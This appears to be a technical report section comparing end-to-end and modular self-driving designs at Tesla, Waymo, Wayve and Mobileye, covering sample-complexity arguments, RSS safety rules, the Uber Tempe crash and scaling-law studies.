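Sutton listed "space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries" among the things researchers should stop building in. A system that must describe each scene as a list of labelled objects builds in objects. geohot (2024), who founded the driver-assistance company comma, drew the same conclusion for cars in *where the bitter lesson ends*, pointing out that human DNA contains nothing about traffic cones, so "there shouldn't be any reference to traffic cones in your codebase".

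Sutton's essay is a good argument against hand-written planners. It is less useful for choosing between the two kinds of learned system, because a network trained on labelled images to find pedestrians also improves with more data and computation, as in Sutton's own vision example. The chess and Go programs he cites won by searching through possible moves, not by copying people. The Go programs also played against themselves, in games that a computer can simulate perfectly and lose without harm. A network that imitates drivers needs more recorded driving, as well as more computation, to improve. Sutton was also writing about the long run, over which computers keep getting faster, whereas the computer in a car already on the road stays the same.

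### What the network outputs besides driving commands

Tesla's cars act on a network's steering and acceleration commands. According to Elluswamy, engineers can also get the same network to identify the occupied space around the car, vehicles, traffic lights, signs and road boundaries, and to forecast how others will move. The network can also answer questions in words. When shown a closed road, its answer cites the detour sign as the reason it must turn left.

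Tesla's network can also rebuild the scene in three dimensions with Gaussian splatting, a technique that represents a scene as a cloud of small, soft-edged blobs. Engineers can view the result from angles that no camera captured. Conventional versions can take half an hour, but Elluswamy says Tesla's takes hundreds of milliseconds. If a car parks too close to its neighbour, engineers can check whether the network misjudged the gap or judged it correctly and steered badly.

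By this report's definition, then, Tesla's network is capable of explicit perception, but these outputs now have a different use. Elluswamy describes them as aids to training and debugging, and says that engineers can attach such reasoning in training and detach it when the car drives. Waymo's system, by contrast, passes its objects and road layout to a separate safety check. If Tesla's network correctly reported a rider in the lane and still steered towards him, that output would help only if other software acted on it.

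### What a large fleet can record

Tesla's largest claimed advantage is the size of its fleet. Elluswamy said that by June 2026, customers had driven over 10 billion miles with Tesla's self-driving software. Waymo's cars had covered a little over 200 million. The table shows how often each fleet should encounter events of different rarity.

| The event happens once in | Expected in 200 million miles | Expected in 10 billion miles |
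|---|---|---|
| 10 million miles | 20 | 1,000 |
| 100 million miles | 2 | 100 |
| 1 billion miles | 0.2 | 10 |
| 100 billion miles | 0.002 | 0.1 |

Cruise put the San Francisco collision in the first two rows. A company with 200 million miles of recorded driving might have two examples of such an event, too few for both training and testing, while one with 10 billion miles would have at least a hundred.

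Counting people's own driving makes the advantage larger. Elluswamy says the whole fleet can produce 500 years of driving a day. That is about 4.4 million hours, or 130 million miles at an average of 30 mph. At that rate, an event that happens once in 10 million miles would occur about 13 times a day across the fleet.

But Tesla doesn't keep all of it. Elluswamy says 500 years of driving is more than the company could ever store, so what matters is how many events the car's software notices and saves. If it catches one in ten, the 1,000 events become 100. Choosing what to save also brings back some of the perception that the driving network was supposed to do without. To save clips of fallen riders, the software needs a detector for fallen riders, or an indirect sign such as hard braking. If a driver steers calmly round the rider, much as the network would have done, the software may not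 save the clip.

Each clip also records only what one driver did. If a driver passes 30 centimetres from the rider's hand without touching it, the recording looks like a success, but it doesn't show how much room was necessary or what would have happened if the rider had rolled over. Clips of other drivers help, as do simulated collisions, which Tesla penalises in training. Miles driven by the software are even less useful for learning how people drive, because they show what a person would have done only where the driver took over.

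Even 10 billion miles of driving can leave most kinds of rare event unseen. If there were 10,000 kinds of dangerous event, each occurring on average once in 100 billion miles, one of them would occur about every 10 million miles. In 10 billion miles the fleet would encounter about 1,000 of these events, nearly all of different kinds, and about 90% of the kinds would not have occurred. The next such event would probably be new to the network.

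Kendall accepts this. "You're never going to see every experience in your training data," he said, and a system with unlimited data would be "just a lookup data table", which nobody can afford to build. The view therefore depends on generalisation, the ability to handle what was not in the training data. Elluswamy's best evidence for it is that Tesla's first software for China drove there with "literally zero China data". That is impressive, but the claim comes from Tesla, and driving in a new country mostly involves familiar things in new arrangements, so it is an easier test than a person lying in the road.

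### Tesla and Wayve on the road

The larger of Tesla's two services is driver assistance. Elluswamy said in June 2026 that the company had put its self-driving software on 1.3 million vehicles, in North America, South Korea, Australia, part of China and the first few European countries. The owner has to supervise the software, so it is Level 2.

The other is a robotaxi service, which began in Austin in mid-2025. Tesla started offering the public rides without a safety monitor in early 2026, and by June it was running cars with no supervisor on board in Austin, Houston and Dallas. On September 3 it announced that these cars had covered a million unsupervised miles, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). On December 2 it announced 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, noted that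 it was unclear whether the total included supervised miles. By then Tesla was also running the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, in Austin and Dallas, and planned to start in Miami on December 10.

For one week in October, Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles in Austin than Waymo's did, but nationally Waymo was still driving seven times as many a week (Lambert, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, 2026). Tesla's service is also limited to set areas, and when the company enlarged its Houston area that month, it had 34 cars to cover it (Lambert, *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion*, 2026). Although Tesla's software needs no HD map, its driverless service has so far spread one city at a time, much as Waymo's did. In *Cybercab Scale-up*, the researcher Paxton (2026) describes Tesla as betting that end-to-end learning will let it expand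 much faster than Waymo, and sees some evidence that it will.

Wayve sells its software to car manufacturers. In the autumn 2025 interview, Kendall said its test cars had driven in more than 500 cities that year. In Tokyo, journalists tried a Nissan with Wayve's software four months after the company's first drive there. When Wayve moved from Britain to the United States, its software needed hundreds of hours of new recordings to get within 10% of its best performance, and it needed less for Germany. Kendall said safety and smoothness carried over well between countries, but knowledge of road signs and local rules did not. These were tests and demonstrations, and he said Wayve and the manufacturers were still working on cars that drive with nobody watching the road.

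## The view that a car must identify what is around it

When nobody is watching the road to catch a car's mistakes, its maker needs strong evidence that serious ones are extremely rare. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) argued in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* that engineers can get this evidence from far fewer examples if they split driving into parts with clear meanings, such as detecting vehicles. Both worked at Mobileye, which sells perception systems to carmakers, so they had a commercial reason to favour that conclusion. But their argument is a short mathematical one, and anyone can examine its assumptions.

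### How many examples each design needs

One example is a car that keeps its lane on a motorway and adjusts its speed to the traffic. In the end-to-end version, one network learns from sensor readings paired with steering and acceleration commands. In the other version, called semantic abstraction, one module detects vehicles in camera images, another detects them by radar, and a third combines the two. Further modules find the lanes and choose the manoeuvre. Each module may be a trained network, so both versions can learn from data.

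Suppose engineers want to know whether a system fails in a fraction ε of situations or in twice that many. At the higher rate, the first failure occurs after 1/(2ε) examples on average, so with far fewer examples, a system with either rate will usually show no failures. Testing an end-to-end system therefore takes on the order of 1/ε examples, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua expected training to take several orders of magnitude more.

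In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) estimated how much driving it would take to show that a self-driving car is safe. Human driving causes about one death per million hours, and they assumed that the public would accept self-driving cars only if they were a thousand times safer. Showing this would take a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles at 30 mph, and any change to the planning software would restart the count. Showing only that a car matches human drivers would take about 30 million miles.

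The modular design saves examples in two ways. Take the module that prevents crashes with other vehicles. It fails when the software misses a vehicle (z₁) and that vehicle is in a dangerous position (z₂):

P(failure) = P(z₂) · P(z₁ | z₂)

The last term is hard to measure, because recordings contain few vehicles in dangerous positions. The 2016 paper assumes it is no larger than P(z₁), the chance of missing a vehicle anywhere in the image, which engineers can measure on ordinary recordings. A tractor parked on the verge doesn't change how anyone steers, so an end-to-end network learns little from it. A vehicle detector can learn from every parked tractor, so it has a better chance of recognising the first one that pulls out in front of the car.

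The other saving comes from redundancy. If the car fails only when several detectors all miss the same vehicle, and their misses are nearly independent, the probabilities multiply:

P(failure) ≤ cᵀ · P(z₁) · P(z₂) · … · P(z_T)

Here each z is a miss by one of T detectors, and c measures how far the misses are from independent, with 1 meaning independent. If three detectors each miss once in a million examples and c is 1.1, the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Nobody could test for a rate that low directly, but by the paper's formula, it takes about 12 million examples without a miss to show with 95% confidence that one detector misses no more than once in a million.

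The 2017 paper uses a more practical version, in which three independent subsystems vote on whether a situation is dangerous. If each subsystem misses a danger, or reports a false one, at a rate of at most p, the majority is wrong at a rate of at most 6cp². If p is one in 100,000 hours and c is 1, that rate is below one in a billion hours. Testing each subsystem then takes on the order of 100,000 hours of recordings instead of a billion.

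### The assumptions behind the saving

Independent sensor failures would justify testing on a small sample, but that sample is too small to confirm the independence. Suppose the camera and the radar each miss one vehicle in a million, but one in 1,000 of the camera's misses involves a trailer so oddly shaped that the radar misses it too. Both then fail together once in a billion examples, rather than the once in a trillion expected if they were independent, and engineers would need about a billion examples to see it happen once. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that sensors fail for different physical reasons. For instance, bad weather may make a camera miss an object but make lidar report one that isn't there. That is reasonable for the sensors, but the software that combines their readings can undo that independence. In the Tesla crash described earlier, the radar detected the truck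 and the software discarded the reading.

The assumption about dangerous positions is more reasonable for tractors than for fallen riders. A person lying near traffic is often there because of a crash, so they are more likely to be in the lane than on the verge. A miss rate measured mostly on people standing on pavements would make the detector look better than it is.

The 2016 paper bounds the whole system's failure rate by twice the sum of the modules' failure rates, plus the chance that the system fails when every module has worked properly. Its weakest assumption is that this chance is close to zero. The paper's example of such a failure is a burst tyre, but the term also covers everything engineers never thought to build a module for, such as the legs of Elluswamy's chickens. Advocates of end-to-end learning think failures of this kind are the main problem.

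The saving from redundancy also does not strictly require explicit perception. A company could train three end-to-end networks on different sensors, but it would still need a way to combine their answers. Taking a vote on whether there is danger ahead requires every network to report danger in the same form.

More general learning theory partly supports the modular side. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) studies systems that reach an answer through a chain of steps. If the training examples show every step, the number of examples needed does not grow with the length of the chain. If they show only the final answer, the number can grow in proportion to the length. But *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a case in which a single step can be arbitrarily hard to learn, yet two steps in a row always give the same result, so the final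 answer takes no examples to learn. Driving probably includes some of both. For example, telling apart every model of parked car is hard, but a driver doesn't need to do it to steer past them.

A network can also fail to learn from final answers alone, however many it gets. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) describes an experiment in which each input was a set of small images, each showing a line that sloped up or down. The network had to work out whether the number of downward lines was odd or even. One version trained on that answer alone for 20,000 steps, and another also trained on the slope of each line, for 2,500 steps. The second did better, and the gap widened with more images per set, until the first made no progress. The corrections the first version received during training were mostly noise. This task is close to a worst case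 because misreading one line reverses the answer, whereas a car braking for the nearest obstacle is usually right whatever is parked further down the street. The experiment shows that end-to-end training can stall, but not that it does so in driving.

### Rules that need distances and objects

Explicit perception also lets engineers apply a safety rule to the car's decisions. The 2017 Mobileye paper proposed a set of such rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The simplest gives the distance a car must keep from the one ahead:

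d = v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B

Here v_r is the following car's speed, v_f is the speed of the car ahead, and ρ is the response time. The following car may accelerate by up to a during that time and then brakes at b or harder, while the car ahead brakes at B at most. If both drive at 50 km/h, with ρ at half a second and a, b and B at 2, 4 and 8 m/s², the required distance is about 23 metres. For a stationary obstacle it is about 35 metres. In the motorcycle scene, the car is 40 metres from the rider and will come within 35 metres in about 0.4 seconds. Under the rule, it must then start braking within half a second, whatever path the planner has chosen.

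"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" proves that a car obeying its following-distance rule never hits the car ahead from behind, as long as the other driver keeps to the assumed limits. More cautious assumptions slow traffic. For example, if B, the hardest braking assumed for the car ahead, is unlimited, the car has to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. The paper proposes that regulators choose the values.

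*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022), an introduction to the method of that name, describes it as breaking safety into "concrete and checkable conditions". The method can check a path from any planner, including an end-to-end network, but only if some part of the software supplies the gap to the other vehicle and that vehicle's speed. If perception misses a rider, the formula has no inputs for him, and the proof doesn't protect him.

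The measurements also have to be accurate where an error would change how the car should drive. In an example from the 2017 paper, a car travelling at 30 m/s approaches a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead. If the vehicle is in its lane, the car must immediately start braking at about 3 m/s², but if it is on the hard shoulder, the car can carry on. The two positions are 5 metres apart, about 3% of the distance to the vehicle. A detector could therefore have a very low average error and still put the vehicle in the wrong lane.

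### Waymo's architecture

Waymo's cars combine learned driving with a check of this general kind. The company's posts describe three networks trained together and a separate layer that checks their output.

The sensor fusion encoder is the fast part. It combines camera, lidar and radar readings over time and produces a list of objects with their properties, along with embeddings, which are long strings of numbers whose meaning the network learns in training. In the motorcycle scene, the object list might include a motorcycle and a person at distances the lidar measured.

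The driving vision-language model works more slowly. Waymo trained it using Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, and then on its own driving data, so that it can use general knowledge to interpret unusual scenes. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire, and the model can signal that the car should turn round or take another route, even though the lanes around the fire may be clear. Waymo says such models are too slow for real-time control and estimate positions too poorly to drive alone.

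The world decoder uses the output of both networks to forecast what other road users will do, draw a detailed map of the road and generate the car's path. Waymo first trains versions of these networks that are too large to run in a car, then trains smaller ones to copy them.

The validation layer then checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, and can block one that risks a collision. Waymo describes this layer as AI-based too, but doesn't specify whether it detects objects itself. The company says the readable objects and road layout make strong checking possible, so a rider missing from the encoder's list may also be missing from the check. The check can still catch cases where the networks identify the rider correctly but choose a path too close to him.

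Waymo rejects both simpler designs. It says the older practice of using one small module for pedestrians and another for traffic lights became "modular spaghetti" that nobody could maintain at scale. It also objects to a single network that turns pixels directly into steering, because people cannot easily work out how the network reached a decision. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, as saying that a single network "makes it very easy to get started" but is "wildly inadequate" for driverless operation at scale. Waymo had built such a network, EMMA, for research and found that it reasoned poorly about space and needed too much computing power. Waymo must also show that its cars are safe, and its engineers can test the encoder separately by checking whether it found every object in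 a scene.

### What Uber's software did in Tempe

The main criticism of explicit perception is that a fixed list of object types fails on anything the list doesn't cover. In the best-documented example, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes what the software did.

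Uber's software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 107 metres away, but never labelled her a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
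| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded her past positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. When it kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" for a moment, it treated her as travelling along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. Even the label "pedestrian" might not have been enough, because the software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians outside a crosswalk.

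Within the software's braking limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph, so it had to start braking no later than about two seconds before impact to avoid hitting her. The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to avoid stopping for false alarms. It then planned only a gradual slowdown, because it braked hard only when that could prevent a crash altogether. The car hit her at 39 mph.

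The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road. She had been looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show. The board also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, which included switching off Volvo's own emergency braking during tests without fully replacing it.

The Uber crash is good evidence against software whose forecasts depend on how it labels an object. Hawke and colleagues later gave a person walking with a bicycle as their example of this weakness. But the sensors had detected the pedestrian, and the software had her position for more than five seconds, so the failure came from what Uber's engineers designed it to do with that information.

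The Tempe crash is also evidence for explicit perception, because investigators could read the software's labels and forecasts at each moment and identify the faulty steps. Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to consider that pedestrians may cross anywhere. It also removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Because the engineers already knew what to fix, the simulation is weak evidence of how the software would handle the next unusual case.

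### Marking space as filled

Engineers can also avoid relying on a fixed list by having the software work out which parts of the space around the car contain something solid, whether or not it can name the thing. An occupancy grid divides that space into small blocks and marks each as filled or empty. *Occ3D* (2023), a set of driving scenes for training and testing such software, also labels each filled block with a type, or as "unknown" if no type applies. Its examples of unlisted objects include a dustbin, a shopping cart and a flying banner.

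*UNCOVER* (2024) adapts the idea for a detector that draws boxes around objects. It first trains the detector on general image collections, which contain many more kinds of object than driving data. The detector was expected to become too closely fitted to those kinds as well, so *UNCOVER* adds a score for how much of each box is filled by objects of any type. The detector can then flag objects it has no name for.

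In Tempe, a grid would have shown a group of filled blocks moving across the road. Software that compared successive grids could have measured that movement, even if the label kept changing. But Uber's software already had a label for unknown objects, "other", and assumed that objects with that label stayed still. A grid would have helped only if the planner had allowed for unknown objects to move.

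Grids also have limits. Most networks that produce them still sort what they find into a fixed list of types plus one catch-all, according to the review *Grid-Centric Traffic Scenario Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2023). Researchers have begun to train networks to produce grids that software can search for any object someone can describe in words. Small objects are also hard to represent. If each block is 40 centimetres across, a person lying on the road fills a single layer about five blocks long and one or two wide.

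Knowing only that a space is occupied also gives the planner less information than knowing what occupies it. A windblown banner and a child may fill a similar space, but a car that brakes hard for every banner will cause crashes.

### How far the camps have converged

Waymo trains its three networks end to end. Dragomir Anguelov, who leads research there, told an interviewer that he wanted a few large components but that engineers had not agreed on whether there should be only one.

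In early systems, a programmer decided what to record about each vehicle, such as its type, its speed and whether it was signalling. Waymo's software now learns what to record. Understanding AI suspects that it uses a method much like the one in a 2024 Waymo research paper, where the numbers for a pedestrian might capture the position of the head and legs. This partly answers Elluswamy's complaint about chicken legs, but engineers find the learned numbers much harder to read than the list of objects they go with.

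Mobileye has also changed its position. In *Autonomous decisions*, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024) accept that a fixed description of the scene cannot capture everything, and that this limits the system however much data it gets. They suggest adding a subsystem that bypasses the description. They also describe an end-to-end network with two outputs, one for driving commands and one for the objects and lanes around the car. Mobileye's current design, described in *Compound AI* (Mobileye, 2025), combines end-to-end learning with separate modules, several kinds of sensor and the RSS rules.

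Tesla's network can also report objects and road edges, though mainly to help with training and debugging. Wayve's published diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", but Understanding AI found no details of how it works, so it may have little in common with Waymo's check. Wayve has also written about an "Emergency Reflex" that could use additional kinds of sensor. Yoshida reported in *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?* that Bosch, the car-parts maker, keeps separate blocks for perception, fusion and planning but can train them together so that the connections between them adapt. When someone at a conference asked how readable those connections remain, Bosch's technology chief gave no clear answer.

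### The disagreements that remain

The camps still disagree about how quickly more driving data removes rare errors. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, calculate that progress can become extremely slow, while Tesla is counting on the size of its fleet. The camps also disagree about whether a network that copies drivers learns why they acted, and so brakes for the hazard and not for the shaking branches. Mobileye's engineers think a driving network learns faster if it is also trained to identify objects, while others expect it to learn what it needs from driving alone.

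Waymo calls lidar and radar indispensable, while Tesla drives with cameras. Both companies simulate events their cars have rarely encountered, and Waymo also uses Gemini's general knowledge, but a simulated or described emergency may differ from a real one in important ways. Driving records from public roads should settle part of the debate, though the companies keep changing their designs. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Yoshida that a Waymo robotaxi rebuilt on end-to-end learning would be "a completely different vehicle", and that Waymo could not simply carry over the earlier safety data.

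## How fast more data reduces rare errors

Whether Tesla's billions of miles can remove the remaining rare errors depends on how much each additional mile helps. Researchers at NVIDIA, Waymo and the Chinese carmaker Li Auto have measured this for driving networks, mostly on ordinary driving. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's calculation for rare events is much more pessimistic.

### Reading a scaling law

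A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's error falls as data, model size or computation grows. Most are power laws:

error = B · D^(−α)

Here D is the amount of data, B is a constant and α is the exponent. Ten times as much data always divides the error by 10^α, whether the total grows from 100 hours of driving to 1,000 or from 100,000 to a million. Cutting the error by a factor of k takes k^(1/α) times as much data, so a small exponent means that much more data is needed.

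| Exponent α | Error left after ten times the data | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to cut the error a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2 times | 100 times |
| 0.5 | 32% | 4 times | 10,000 times |
| 0.25 | 56% | 16 times | 10⁸ times |
| 0.1 | 79% | 1,024 times | 10²⁰ times |

The 1/ε examples in Mobileye's 2016 argument correspond to an exponent of 1. The driving networks in the studies below improved much more slowly.

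Researchers often add a floor E to the formula, so that error = E + B · D^(−α). The floor is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Some of it may be unavoidable, because nobody can predict which side of a parked van a driver will choose. Some may come from a network that is too small or an input that lacks relevant information. Only the part of the error above the floor shrinks at the rate α as data increases.

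### Measurements on ordinary driving

In an early large study, *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024), Zheng, Yang and colleagues from Li Auto and the Chinese Academy of Sciences collected about 4 million driving demonstrations, or 30,000 hours. Their network took in camera and lidar data and learned to output a map, occupied space and other road users' movements along with the car's path. They trained it on six datasets, ranging from 10,000 demonstrations to all 4 million. In open-loop tests, the error in the planned path fell as a power law of the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.188. At that rate, 400 times the data would remove about two-thirds of the error.

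Zheng and colleagues also rebuilt 100 recorded scenes for closed-loop tests. The scores for navigation and efficiency rose steadily with more data, but those for safety and comfort rose quickly at first and then more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. They suspect that once the planned path is close to the recorded one, further small corrections rarely affect safety. They had not fully matched the open-loop and closed-loop tests, so some of the difference may come from the tests.

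In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), Naumann, Gu and colleagues trained a simpler network at NVIDIA, with no explicit perception. It turned camera images, the car's motion and a route instruction into a path for the next three seconds. They trained it on ten datasets, each twice the size of the last, from 16 to 8,192 hours of driving, and tested it on roads in other places. The error at the end of the path fell toward a floor, and the part above the floor shrank as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of about 0.4. On a scale where the largest error is 1, the floor was 0.54, and by the formula the error at 8,192 hours was 0.58. Unlimited data would therefore reduce the error by only about 7% more. They estimated that a 1% improvement would take another 4,000 hours of driving, and a 5% improvement another 273,000.

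Tesla's fleet drives 273,000 hours in about an hour and a half, going by Elluswamy's figure of 500 years of driving a day. A company with that fleet would not run out of recordings, but a network this small would hardly improve with that much data. When Naumann and colleagues roughly doubled the size of the part that processes images, the network needed only about 3,000 hours to perform as well as the smaller one had with 8,192.

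They also ran a closed-loop test on two simulated highway scenes with little traffic, measuring how far the car drove before it left the road. The distance grew until the training set reached 256 hours, then stayed at about one kilometre even though the open-loop error kept falling. PilotNet, also from NVIDIA, had averaged 500 km between takeovers on real highways by 2020, so the plateau is probably due to the simple network and the simulator as much as to any limit on learning from data.

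Waymo's much larger study, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), used 447,000 hours of driving by the company's human safety drivers. It trained 84 networks, with between 900,000 and 118 million weights, to forecast the movements of the car and other road users over the next 11 seconds. The networks took their input from Waymo's perception software, including the positions and speeds of other road users, the road layout and the state of the traffic lights. The loss fell as a power law in the amount of computation, again with a floor. With ten times the computation, the best choice was a network about four times as large, trained on a little under three times as many examples.

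For the same amount of computation, the best driving network was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed correspondingly more examples. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is partly because so much driving is straight ahead, so a network must process many recordings to encounter less common manoeuvres.

Unlike the other two groups, they found that closed-loop results kept improving, with failures falling steadily as computation grew. They counted a 30-second simulation as a failure if the car caused a collision, or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Many earlier studies compared different designs, but they changed only the scale of one simple design, and they think this may explain why their open-loop and closed-loop results matched better. However, their score counts a slow car the same as a collision. They also measured only how planning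 improves when perception software supplies the scene, so their results don't show how quickly a car stops missing fallen riders.

In a result that favours companies with large fleets, networks that Waymo trained only on the movements of other road users could forecast the car's own path. Ten miles of watching others were as useful for training as two to three miles of the car's own driving. A network can therefore learn something from every vehicle in a recording, provided software has first detected and tracked those vehicles.

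Extrapolating these formulas gives mixed results. For networks that generate driving video, *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) fitted formulas to more than 200 training runs, then predicted the loss of a network eight times larger than any of them to within 3.6%. Naumann and colleagues' formula was too optimistic, predicting that a network would need 4,793 hours of driving to reach an accuracy that actually took 8,192. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) argues that training a network to predict future images as well as the car's path can also change how fast more data reduces errors.

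### Rare scenes and chosen clips

These averages don't show how quickly rare errors fall. Naumann and colleagues left out unusual cases because such cases are hard to define and label. Their nearest comparison was between lane keeping, which made up 92% of the data, and lane changes, which made up 3%. The error for lane changes started much higher and fell a little more slowly, with an exponent of 0.35 against 0.41 for lane keeping. After 8,192 hours of driving data, the error was still 1.54 metres for lane changes and 0.88 metres for lane keeping.

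Zheng and colleagues came closer by adding clips of two uncommon manoeuvres that their network handled badly, while keeping the total at 2 million demonstrations. For joining the main part of a highway from a side road, an increase from 643 demonstrations, or about 0.03% of the data, to 2,569 cut the error by about a quarter. For changing lanes to leave for a side road, an increase from 4,972 to 21,836 cut it by a third. These results imply exponents of roughly 0.2 and 0.27, slightly better than the 0.188 for data in general, and they took thousands of extra clips instead of millions. But both manoeuvres are routine for human drivers, and they may have been easier for the network to learn because it could already merge and change lanes.

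To test how well a network copes with situations it has never trained on, the group also removed every example of two situations, including steering round an obstacle at highway speed, and trained it on the other 21 types. With 50,000 demonstrations, the network did noticeably worse on the missing situations than on similar ones. With 2 million, it did better at the highway obstacle than at situations it had trained on. It could combine high-speed driving, learned from some clips, with going round obstacles slowly, learned from others. A rider lying in the road at night may also be a combination of familiar things, but only if the network has learned what a person lying down looks like.

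Engineers can do better still by choosing clips systematically. In *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) started with a network trained on 1,000 ten-second clips and a pool of 31,539 more from four cities. Using short trial runs, they fitted a curve for each city showing how quickly the network improved with more clips and where the improvement levelled off. Their program then repeatedly took the next clip from the city with the largest predicted gain. Clips from Boston and Singapore helped most at first, those from Pittsburgh later, and those from Las Vegas least.

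Training on 4,000 clips chosen by the method raised the network's score from 72.0 to 84.3 out of 100, compared with 80.4 for 4,000 random clips. The score combines measures such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. The method could match random selection with about 82% fewer clips, or about 63% fewer when the pool already consisted of difficult scenes. Choosing the clips the network was least certain about raised the score to only 73.5. One possible reason is that a network is often uncertain because several paths are equally good, and training on such clips improves it little.

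*A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) calls for the same shift in focus from the quantity of data to its value. Still, Dimlioglu and colleagues' score is an average over city driving, so the saving they measured may not hold for emergencies. Data on emergencies is also much harder to collect.

*VZCrash* (2026) illustrates how hard it is to find crashes in driving data. Its researchers recorded 735,000 harsh-driving events from about 123,000 vehicles over two days in February 2026. When they checked the events by hand, only 143 were crashes. A company that saved every harsh event would store about 5,100 clips for each crash. The researchers also trained networks to detect crashes from motion-sensor readings. A network trained on 1% of their dataset raised 561 false alarms, while one trained on all of it raised 10. This improvement is far steeper than in any of the driving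 studies, but detecting crashes is simpler than driving, and crashes were not rare in training because the researchers had built the dataset around them.

### Mobileye's calculation

In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that training on ordinary driving makes rare events harder to learn. Suppose half of all drivers turn left at a fork and half turn right, and the recordings don't show where they were heading. A network that gives each direction a probability of 50% is exactly right. But each recording shows only one choice, so training still pushes the network's weights slightly towards "left" or "right". These pushes cancel out on average, but never exactly, and the remainder disturbs what the network has learned about other things.

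Suppose a model trains on T examples, one at a time, and a rare event makes up a fraction p of them, so it appears about pT times. Each appearance moves the relevant weights in the same direction, so the useful signal grows in proportion to pT.

The pushes from ordinary examples behave like a random walk, which after T steps is typically about √T from its starting point. The walk spreads over d directions, where d is the number of dimensions of the problem. Only a small part of it falls along the one direction that matters for the rare event, so the noise there is about √(T/d). The ratio of signal to noise is:

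pT ÷ √(T/d) = p√(Td)

For the network to learn the event reliably, this ratio must be at least about 1, so T must be at least about 1/(d·p²). If p is one in a million and d is 1,000, T must be at least about 1/(1,000 × 10⁻¹²), or a billion examples, of which 1,000 would contain the event. An event ten times rarer would require 100 times as many examples, of which 10,000 would contain it.

Real emergencies are much rarer than one example in a million. Cruise estimated that a collision like its San Francisco one happens at most once in 10 million miles. Waymo's study cut its recordings into about 1,200 examples per hour, so at 30 mph, an event that happens once in 10 million miles would be one example in 400 million. With d at 1,000, the formula requires about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ examples, which Tesla's fleet would take around 80 years to drive. With d at 100,000, the fleet would need ten months. The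 calculation gives no way to choose d for a real driving network, so it cannot show whether Tesla's fleet is large enough.

### From one rare event to an exponent of 0.1

To calculate the total error, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that the kinds of rare events follow a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common kind has a probability proportional to i^(−β). The closer β is to 1, the heavier the tail, with more of the total probability in very rare kinds.

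If β = 1.25 and the network has learned the i most common kinds, its error ε is the combined probability of the rest, which is proportional to i^(−0.25). To cut the error to a tenth, it must learn 10⁴ times as many kinds. The probability of the i-th kind is proportional to i^(−1.25), so the rarest kind it must learn is 10⁵ times rarer than the rarest it knew before. The data needed grows as 1/p², so the network needs 10¹⁰ times as much.

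Cutting the error tenfold takes 10¹⁰ times the data, so the error is inversely proportional to the amount of data raised to the power 0.1. Cutting it a hundredfold takes 10²⁰ times the data, more than any fleet could record. In general the exponent is (β − 1)/(2β). A lighter tail with β = 2 gives an exponent of 0.25, and a hundredfold cut then takes 10⁸ times the data.

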